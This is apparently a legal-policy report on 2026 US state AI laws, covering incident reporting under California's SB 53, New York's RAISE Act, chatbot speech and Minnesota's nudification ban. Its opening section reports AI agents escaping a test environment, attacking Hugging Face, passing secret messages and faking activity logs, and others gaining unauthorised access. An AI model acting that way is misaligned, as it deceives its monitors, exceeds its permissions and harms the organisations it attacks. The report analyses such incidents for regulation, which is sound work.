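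Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the attack against SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The law lists four kinds, and three of them require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

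They thought the first two conditions were arguably met. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the law excludes only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. In July, however, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

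Later evidence suggests that they had. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log clearly deceives whoever monitors it. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. The dispute is over whether the incident made a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. Cal OES answered before METR's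 report came out, and the case for requiring an incident report now looks stronger.

The question might have been easier to answer under an earlier draft of SB 53. Late changes limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model now counts only if someone dies or is injured, unless the incident qualifies under the deception category. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

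Even if a report had been mandatory, California would not have learned how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice or whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They suggest requiring a short notice at first and a full report once the company has contained the problem, and letting the state demand more details. They also want companies to report surprising or dangerous capabilities before anyone is hurt. That seems right, since a state would find out about 50 deaths without a confidential report.

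The number of reports filed under SB 53 is not public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer-protection committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual summary from Cal OES should help, but if it shows no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe or the law's definition of an incident was too narrow to include what happened.

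States without a frontier law had to rely on a letter to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent it on 4 August on behalf of a coalition of fifteen states, complaining that the company had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" environment was in fact secure or isolated. The letter cites news stories for what happened, and California was not much better informed despite its reporting law.

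### Attempts to strengthen the law

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its change of position is useful to legislators, though OpenAI was already under investigation and had an obvious interest in looking cooperative. In November, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still defends the law's basic design. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them choose their safety practices and collects evidence on whether those practices work. On this view, nobody yet knows enough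 to write the eventual rules, and SB 53 is a first step towards them.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

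An annual audit might not have caught the flaw that the agents exploited, but it would have placed fewer restrictions on investigators. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. They had to accept those limits because OpenAI was giving them access voluntarily. An auditor with a legal right of access could have insisted on examining the activity from May.

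### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no official could enforce it during 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is much closer to California's law. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and use a $500 million revenue threshold.

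Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original bill allowed $10 million and $30 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California.

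The more important difference is that New York's law creates a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules, and the department has experience collecting reports on cyberattacks from the firms it supervises. The office could ask developers for the details that California's reports leave out. But New York defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face would raise the same doubts. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315, with that definition.

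### Companion chatbots, Texas and Colorado

Other state laws deal with harms closer to those raised in the attorneys general's letters and lawsuits. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, a definition that may include general assistants such as ChatGPT. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Texas has a general AI law that took effect in January 2026, and Colorado passed one in 2024.

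| Law | Main duties | Who enforces it | Right to cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | Say that the chatbot is AI if users might be misled; publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation; probably also the attorney general, through the Unfair Competition Law | No |
| New York's companion law | Keep a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | No |
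| Texas | Don't build or deploy AI intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general | Yes, 60 days |
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like | Attorney general | A defence for companies that find and fix a violation and follow a recognised risk standard |

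Outsiders can easily check compliance with the two companion laws. A tester can open an account, talk for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. The reminder may do little good, though, because someone who has spent weeks confiding in a chatbot already knows that it is software.

Texas's AI law gives the attorney general strong powers to demand information about an AI system, but its intent requirement makes it a poor fit for sycophancy. A developer whose chatbot encourages a suicidal user by agreeing with everything they say did not intend that result. The state's older consumer-protection statute is probably more useful against such a company.

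Colorado's law has faced the most obstacles. It mainly concerns employers, lenders and the companies that supply their software, so it affects a frontier developer only when its model is used for decisions such as hiring or lending. The legislature postponed its start to June 2026. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026 to block the law on constitutional grounds. xAI had already sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a state law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

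### Cost and conflicting rules

Developers object that every new state law means more paperwork and another set of definitions, and many want Congress to replace state laws with a single standard. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly meets this request. It lets Cal OES accept a comparable federal standard for incident reports, but a company that chooses to follow that standard and then breaks it also violates California law.

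Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that he had no regrets about opposing SB 1047 because regulation should come from Washington. Wiener replies that the warnings opponents had called science fiction turned out to be right. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, compared the issue to national security, where governments prepare for an attack before it comes.

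The complaint about cost is weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both laws impose their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and those companies were already publishing safety policies and reports on new models. Anthropic made much the same point when it endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Conflict among the frontier laws is not yet a serious problem either. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's too. The objection would be stronger if states began to require different tests or safeguards for the same model, because sending three reports about one model is far easier than training three versions of it. The objection already has some merit for rules like Colorado's, which cover many smaller businesses that buy AI software and have no legal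 team to compare statutes.

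## When does official pressure on a chatbot's answers violate free speech?

Under the First Amendment, an official may criticise a chatbot's answers and ask the company to change them, but may not threaten legal trouble to suppress or punish speech. The secretaries of state who wrote to Elon Musk about Grok in 2024 acted within that rule. Missouri's attorney general probably did not when he demanded records from AI companies in July 2025 because their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The law is less settled for lawsuits and statutes, partly because no appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech at all.

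### Persuasion and coercion

Lawyers call informal government pressure on what a company says or carries "jawboning". The Supreme Court set the basic rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered bad for the young. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor's compliance "was not voluntary".

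All nine justices reaffirmed the rule in 2024, in a case that the National Rifle Association (NRA) brought against Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)* reproduces much of the opinion. Vullo had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would care less about unrelated infractions if they stopped insuring gun groups. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The Court held that officials break the rule if a reasonable person would understand them to "convey a threat of adverse government action in order to punish or suppress" speech.

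Vullo pointed out that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal, but the Court said this did not excuse her. She could enforce insurance law, but not to silence the NRA. Likewise, an attorney general who finds a real violation by an AI company can enforce the law, but not to change the chatbot's politics.

Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn't Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists four factors lower courts have used to separate persuasion from coercion: the official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion against relying on such lists instead of asking whether there was a threat.

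A federal appeals court dismissed *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* in 2025, even though the NRA had won on the law. The court found that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages when the law was not clear at the time. A company under pressure will usually do better to ask for an injunction rather than damages.

Users have a harder time getting into court. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials for allegedly pressing platforms to remove posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they could not seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. According to the summary of the ruling on FindLaw, they had mostly failed to link a particular restriction to a particular official's communications. In one instance they never said when Facebook had acted against the post.

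A chatbot user would find that connection even harder to prove, because developers change their models often and rarely say why an answer is different. The developer could sue much more easily, but it may prefer to comply and avoid a fight, so some unlawful pressure will never reach a judge.

### The Grok letter and the Missouri demands

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had given misleading answers when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a letter even though its Copilot chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone. Bailey said the companies might be deceiving consumers, asked for internal records on how they shaped their chatbots' answers, and suggested that they could lose their protection under Section 230. He could not have carried out that last threat,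 because Section 230 is a federal law that no state official can withdraw.

| Factor | Secretaries of state to Musk, 2024 | Missouri to four companies, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | A request, with an explanation of the error | An accusation and a demand for records |
| Power over the company | Little; the offices generally can't sue | Can investigate and sue |
| The company's reaction | X ignored private complaints for days, then added a link | No known change to the rankings |
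| Consequences mentioned | None | A consumer-protection case and the loss of legal immunity |

Whether official pressure violates free speech depends as much on the subject of the chatbot's answer as on the official's tone. A ballot deadline is a fact set by the state. There is no correct ranking of presidents on antisemitism, however, so an official who demands a better ranking is demanding a different opinion.

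Bailey's one respectable argument was that customers have reason to feel cheated if a company advertises its chatbot as neutral while its staff secretly tune it against one politician. But a single unwelcome ranking is weak evidence of secret tuning, because a model trained on a lot of journalism critical of Trump could produce the same answer without anyone at the company intending it.

Officials see the danger of jawboning clearly when the other party does it. Missouri was one of the two states that had sued over federal pressure on social media platforms, and Bailey's office had pursued that case to the Supreme Court. Republican attorneys general had also sided with the NRA against Vullo, in a brief that Montana filed and 22 other states joined (State of Montana, 2024).

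### Could the same powers punish unwelcome opinions?

Bailey relied on the same kind of statute that other states now use to protect teenagers from chatbots. This overlap is the best reason to worry about state pressure on AI companies, because anyone elected attorney general gets these powers and can reuse a broad complaint written by the other party. Bailey could easily have used the December 2025 letter's definition of "delusional" output, which covers anything false or likely to mislead.

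A company can also give in without anyone noticing. It might train its chatbot to refuse political questions or to speak more kindly of whoever is in office. Users in every state would get the new answers without knowing that an official had asked for them.

Defenders of state action reply that the First Amendment has never protected false claims about products as it protects opinions, and does not protect sexual images of real children at all. They are right, and much of what the states have done falls into these two categories. A company that tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers is advertising, and states have policed false advertising for a century.

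But the reply applies more to what a company says about its chatbot than to what the chatbot says about the world. The Supreme Court held in 2012, in a case about a man who lied about winning a medal, that a statement does not lose protection just because it is false. There is also no general exception for speech that may harm children. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A judge would therefore find it easier to uphold an order against coaching a suicidal teenager than one against discussing suicide with teenagers.

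An official can ask whether they would send the same letter if the answer had favoured their own side. The secretaries would have objected to a wrong deadline whichever party it hurt, but Bailey probably would not have written to OpenAI if ChatGPT had ranked Joe Biden last.

### Resisting an investigative demand

A company that receives a formal investigative demand can ask a state court to narrow it or set it aside. If the company thinks the official is punishing it for its speech, it can also sue for retaliation in federal court, where it must show that the First Amendment protects the speech, that the demand would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was the reason for the demand.

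Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, used this route against Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general. In November 2023 it reported that major companies' advertisements were appearing beside extremist posts on X. Paxton then demanded many records about its reporting and operations. Media Matters sued in January 2024, and Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington, D.C. blocked the demand. He later blocked a demand from Bailey too, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Preliminarily Blocks Missouri AG's Enforcement of AG's Investigative Demand*. A federal appeals court upheld the order against Paxton in May 2025, less than two months before Bailey wrote to the AI companies.

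The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in favour of First Choice, the pregnancy counselling group, makes it easier to start a suit over an official's demand for information, as long as the demand burdens the target's speech or association. OpenAI could plausibly claim such a burden if an official demanded its internal records on why a chatbot ranks a president last, because those records are a lot like a reporter's notes.

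Motive is usually the difficult part to prove in a retaliation claim. Bailey made it easier by naming the answer that offended him. An attorney general with the same aim could cite a few consumer complaints, ask neutral questions about accuracy and not mention Trump. Retaliation law therefore works less well against discreet officials than against those who want publicity for what they are doing.

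A target also has reason to act quickly, because federal judges are reluctant to interfere once a state has started its own case in state court. ActBlue, which processes donations to Democratic campaigns, asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to intervene after Paxton had already sued it in Texas, and called his suit a sham (Stearns, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*).

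### Is a chatbot's answer speech, and whose?

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a private suit over a Florida boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

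Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge took a more traditional approach in a radio host's libel suit against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer. She applied the ordinary rules of libel, which protect careful publishers, and ruled for OpenAI.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites *Garcia* and several later rulings on related technology. In one, a federal appeals court found that computer code for printing guns was not expressive. In another, a Minnesota judge refused in March 2026 to dismiss the state's suit against TikTok, treating the app's addictive features as conduct. Neither case involved a machine that writes sentences, so both are weak guides to how courts should treat a chatbot.

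If the output is speech, it might belong to the developer, which decides in post-training what kind of answers the model should give. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that social media companies are expressing themselves when they choose which posts to show. A developer that writes a rule on how its chatbot should discuss presidents is making a similar choice and has a good claim to protection when a state attacks that choice.

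The free speech claim is weaker for an answer that nobody chose. OpenAI did not decide to tell a particular teenager that two drugs were safe together, and the answer went against its policies. The teenager's interest in receiving information hardly extends to false information about an overdose. A court could sensibly protect the chatbot's political answers from officials like Bailey and still let a family sue over the drug answer.

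### Why Section 230 fits badly

If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook, because Section 230 bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law defines a provider of information as anyone at least partly responsible for creating or developing it.

That definition is a problem for chatbot makers because neither the user who asks the question nor the millions of strangers who supplied the training data wrote the answer. The developer's case is strongest when the chatbot repeats a passage from a website word for word and links to it, much as a search engine does, and weakest when the chatbot composes the text itself, as with a suicide note.

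No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot wrote. In 2008, a federal appeals court held in a case about a flatmate-finding website that a site loses its Section 230 immunity for illegal content it helps to develop. A model that writes the whole answer seems to do more than help develop it. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the Florida case, which suggests that its lawyers also doubted that it applied.

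A developer that claims an answer as its own speech also weakens any argument that somebody else provided it. xAI has told a Minnesota court that Grok's pictures are ones "that users create". That description would help xAI under Section 230, but the state used it to argue that xAI has no speech of its own to defend.

Minnesota has the opposite problem, because if it persuades a judge that Grok is a tool that only helps users make their own images, it will also strengthen any claim by xAI to immunity under Section 230. The state quotes a 2019 ruling that tools for communicating other people's content are not content themselves, and the court in that case was explaining why Section 230 protected a website.

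### Minnesota's ban on nudification

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that was not visible in the original, so realistically that a reasonable person would think it belonged to the person pictured. The law exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user, such as ordinary photo-editing software. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the person pictured can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages.

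Minnesota's law banning AI "nudification" technology penalises the makers of the tools, whereas most deepfake laws penalise the people who make the images (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). According to xAI's complaint, as reported by TechSpot, a company whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion at the maximum rate (100,000 × $500,000).

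xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that the state may ban the distribution of fake nudes of people who did not consent, but argues that this law goes much further. Gizmodo reported one of its examples, an AI picture of Governor J.D. Pritzker of Illinois and former governor Chris Christie of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers.

| xAI's objection | Minnesota's answer |
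| --- | --- |
| The law bans pictures that the person agreed to, or even made of themselves | An adult who wants a nude photo can take one |
| It covers body parts that people show in public, as in pictures of swimmers or shirtless men | The harm is in exposing what someone chose to cover in that photo |
| It catches political satire | Parody isn't realistic enough to count, and satirists can still use Photoshop |
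| It punishes companies that try to prevent misuse | xAI can identify illegal use and can switch the feature off |

Minnesota's answers on consent and satire are its weakest. A state can't normally ban one way of making a lawful picture just because there are other ways to make it, and some satire works because it looks real. But a consent exception would be hard to apply, since Grok can't tell from a photo whether the person in it has agreed. The state could instead have given a defence to companies with effective safeguards. Texas's law partly does this. Levy and Ortutay explain that it makes a site liable if the site knew there was no consent or failed to take the image down promptly.

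The standard a judge applies may decide the case. If the law targets what a picture shows, it faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that no less restrictive law would work as well. If it targets only conduct, the state must show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Minnesota says it is regulating a tool and compares Grok's feature to a lock pick. Its argument seems doubtful, because nobody can tell whether a company has broken the law without looking at what the picture shows.

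The state has a stronger argument against xAI's attempt to have the whole law struck down. To succeed, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. xAI told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child exploitation. It gave no comparable figure for the lawful pictures the ban would stop.

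Some free-speech advocates agree with xAI about the law's wording, though not about Grok. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the bill but now opposes the law, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). Techdirt argues that legislators ignored guidance from the Minnesota Supreme Court, which in 2020 upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent and explained which of its limits made it constitutional.

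### Who is winning in court

On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. Frank (2026), in *Order*, reasoned that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm was not immediate. He refused again on 4 September, finding that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

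By then xAI had, by its own account, disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and was moderating over 10% more of their image-editing prompts (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). The change made it harder to argue that the company faced an imminent fine. Nobody appears to have tested Grok from inside the state.

Minnesota also argued that xAI stood to lose only money, which it could recover later in court. But states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so xAI may have no way to recover its losses if the law turns out to be unconstitutional.

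The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold on 2 October while it considers xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota, though not a ruling on the Constitution. The Eighth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal since. While the order lasts, xAI can restore the feature in Minnesota without risking a fine under this law.

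### Laws against election deepfakes

In February, the same appeals court had been less sympathetic to a challenge to Minnesota's election-deepfake law. The 2023 law, whose text appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), makes it a crime to spread a deepfake of someone without their consent within 90 days before an election, if the person spreading it knows or should know it is fake. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, and the court held that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI may have done better because it waited less than three months.

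Musk's company X has also challenged Minnesota's election law. In December 2025 a judge denied X's request for an early ruling because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. So the law has survived because of who sued and when, and no court has found it consistent with the First Amendment.

California's experience is a better guide to how such laws will fare, because a federal court there ruled on the main question and blocked the state's ban on deceptive election deepfakes as a violation of free speech. The result is unsurprising, since courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and a ban on misleading videos of candidates can easily cover jokes about them.

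In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a second California law, which required large platforms to remove or label such videos, because it conflicted with Section 230. Users had made the videos, and the platforms only carried them. If Grok made the video, xAI would have a much weaker claim to Section 230 protection, but the free-speech objection to the state's law would be just as strong.

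## How far can one state reach, and can the federal government override it?

A state can usually enforce its law against an AI company based elsewhere, as long as the company does business with the state's residents. Congress could override most such laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to fight state AI laws. A year later, no court appears to have struck down such a law at the federal government's request, but Colorado has replaced the only law that Trump singled out.

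### Which courts can hear a case

A court can give orders to a defendant only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that person or company. The courts of a company's home state always have this power, so California's courts can hear almost any claim against OpenAI. Courts in other states need a link between the company, the state and the claim.

In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court explained how closely a claim must be linked to a company's activity in a state. A woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington State, so it argued that nothing it did in Montana had caused the accident. The Court ruled unanimously that Montana's courts could hear the case, because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same model there and a claim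 only has to "arise out of or relate to" what a company does in the state.

OpenAI would have an even weaker objection than Ford's, because it provides ChatGPT directly to people in Florida. Sam Altman has a stronger objection, because a company's business in a state does not by itself give that state jurisdiction over its chief executive. Florida will therefore have to connect its claims to his own conduct.

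Ford had courted customers in Montana, but many online services treat every state alike. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), Shopify processed a Californian's online payment and allegedly put tracking software on his phone. Shopify argued that it operated nationwide and had not targeted California in particular. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled against Shopify and overruled its own earlier cases requiring a "forum-specific focus", according to *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. Under that requirement, a company could do business in all fifty states and avoid such suits nearly everywhere. Public Citizen's *En Banc Ninth Circuit Rejects Differential Targeting Requirement for E-Commerce Personal Jurisdiction* explains that it was enough that Shopify's contacts with California were its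 "own choice" and not accidental.

*Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the decision as an outlier. Courts had been reluctant to find jurisdiction when a product reached a state only because a customer there chose to use it. This criticism has some force for a hobbyist who puts an image generator online and is sued in a distant state, but little for a company with paying subscribers in every state.

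Arizona, Idaho and Montana are in the Ninth Circuit, but they sued OpenAI in state courts, which do not have to follow *Briskin*. The states probably won't need *Briskin*, because *Ford* binds every court in the country.

### When a state rule burdens other states too much

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct this trade even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state generally can't favour its own businesses over outsiders. Courts can also strike down a law that treats local and outside businesses alike if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

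The leading modern case concerns California's ban on selling pork from animals whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers complained that because cuts from one pig go to many places, farmers across the country would have to rebuild their barns to keep selling to California. AI companies make much the same complaint about California's laws.

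In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' suit by five votes to four. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has practical effects in other states. But such laws can still be challenged, because six justices kept the test that weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost partly because one of those five, Amy Coney Barrett, did not think judges could weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

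A rule on what a chatbot may tell Minnesotans should survive under *Ross*, since the state is regulating a service that its residents use. A rule on how to train the model is more vulnerable because a developer trains a model once, often in another state, and can't confine the effects to customers in one state. However, California won in *Ross* even though pig farmers also couldn't apply its rule to only the meat sold there.

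California's frontier law, SB 53, looks fairly safe because it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, which costs far less than training a model differently. California would find it much harder to defend a law forbidding OpenAI to offer a model to people in Ohio, because *Ross* left in place older decisions against states that directly control transactions unconnected to them.

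### Why one state's demand can change the product everywhere

A developer that changes its product for one state has to maintain and test a second version with every new release. It also has to work out where each user is, usually from an internet address, which can easily be wrong for travellers or disguised with a virtual private network. And it has to explain to parents in Ohio why their children lack a safeguard that children in Utah have. These difficulties help explain the California effect, in which companies adopt the strictest state's rule everywhere.

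A state law does not always change a product nationwide. Ticong reported that xAI restricted Grok's image tool specifically for Minnesota after the state banned nudification, and described the result as a different version of Grok. A filter is relatively easy to limit by location, and xAI had good reason not to apply this one nationwide because it was suing to overturn the law.

Minnesota's experience also makes it harder for companies to argue that a state is setting rules for the whole country. If xAI can restrict an image tool in one state, a judge may doubt that a similar law would force it to change the tool everywhere. The companies' argument would be more credible against a law that required them to retrain a model.

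### Congress rejects a moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy group. They included Phil Weiser of Colorado, whose governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

Senators first tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version that exempted some child-safety laws, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that almost any child-safety rule for chatbots burdens AI, and Blackburn dropped the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

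The vote overstates how many senators opposed overriding state law, because the compromise had already collapsed and senators had little reason to vote for a lost cause. Republican leaders tried again within months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that the leaders were circulating new language and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress to object. Congress left the language out, and Trump turned to an executive order.

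### Why an executive order can't cancel a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties and the statutes Congress passes. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so a state judge hearing a case against OpenAI can ignore it.

Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law, but only by using power that Congress has given them. Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general, quotes a 1986 Supreme Court decision that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it that power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC makes the same point about presidents and has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025.

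Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore relied on lawsuits, money and requests to bodies that might have the power he lacked.

| What Trump ordered | Due | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado and supported its suit against Minnesota |
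| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Still missing on 24 April |
| A notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March | Still missing on 24 April |
| An FTC statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March | A draft on 1 July |
| A Federal Communications Commission inquiry into a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Had to wait for the list |
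| A proposal for Congress | No date | A four-page framework in March |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), which reported the missed deadlines, also reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to get individual bills changed. These calls are also jawboning, though of lawmakers instead of companies. They may have achieved more than the formal steps, since a legislator can drop a bill without anyone having to defend the president's legal theory in court.

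The broadband threat concerned a $42.45 billion federal programme. Only about half was going towards building networks, according to S&P Global, and Trump wanted to withhold the rest from states whose AI laws he opposed. Congress had set up the programme to connect homes to the internet, and the Supreme Court has said that conditions on grants must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Trump told the Commerce Department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatened broadband, presumably to show that his condition was related to the programme's purpose. The link seems weak, because a rural home in Colorado needs the same cable whether or not the state regulates hiring software.

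Trump also asked agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other grants. A state with a disfavoured law could keep its money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. This could have set a governor who wanted the money against an attorney general who wanted to enforce the law.

### The Justice Department's two interventions

Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination was the only state AI law Trump named in his order (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case fifteen days later. The motion appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

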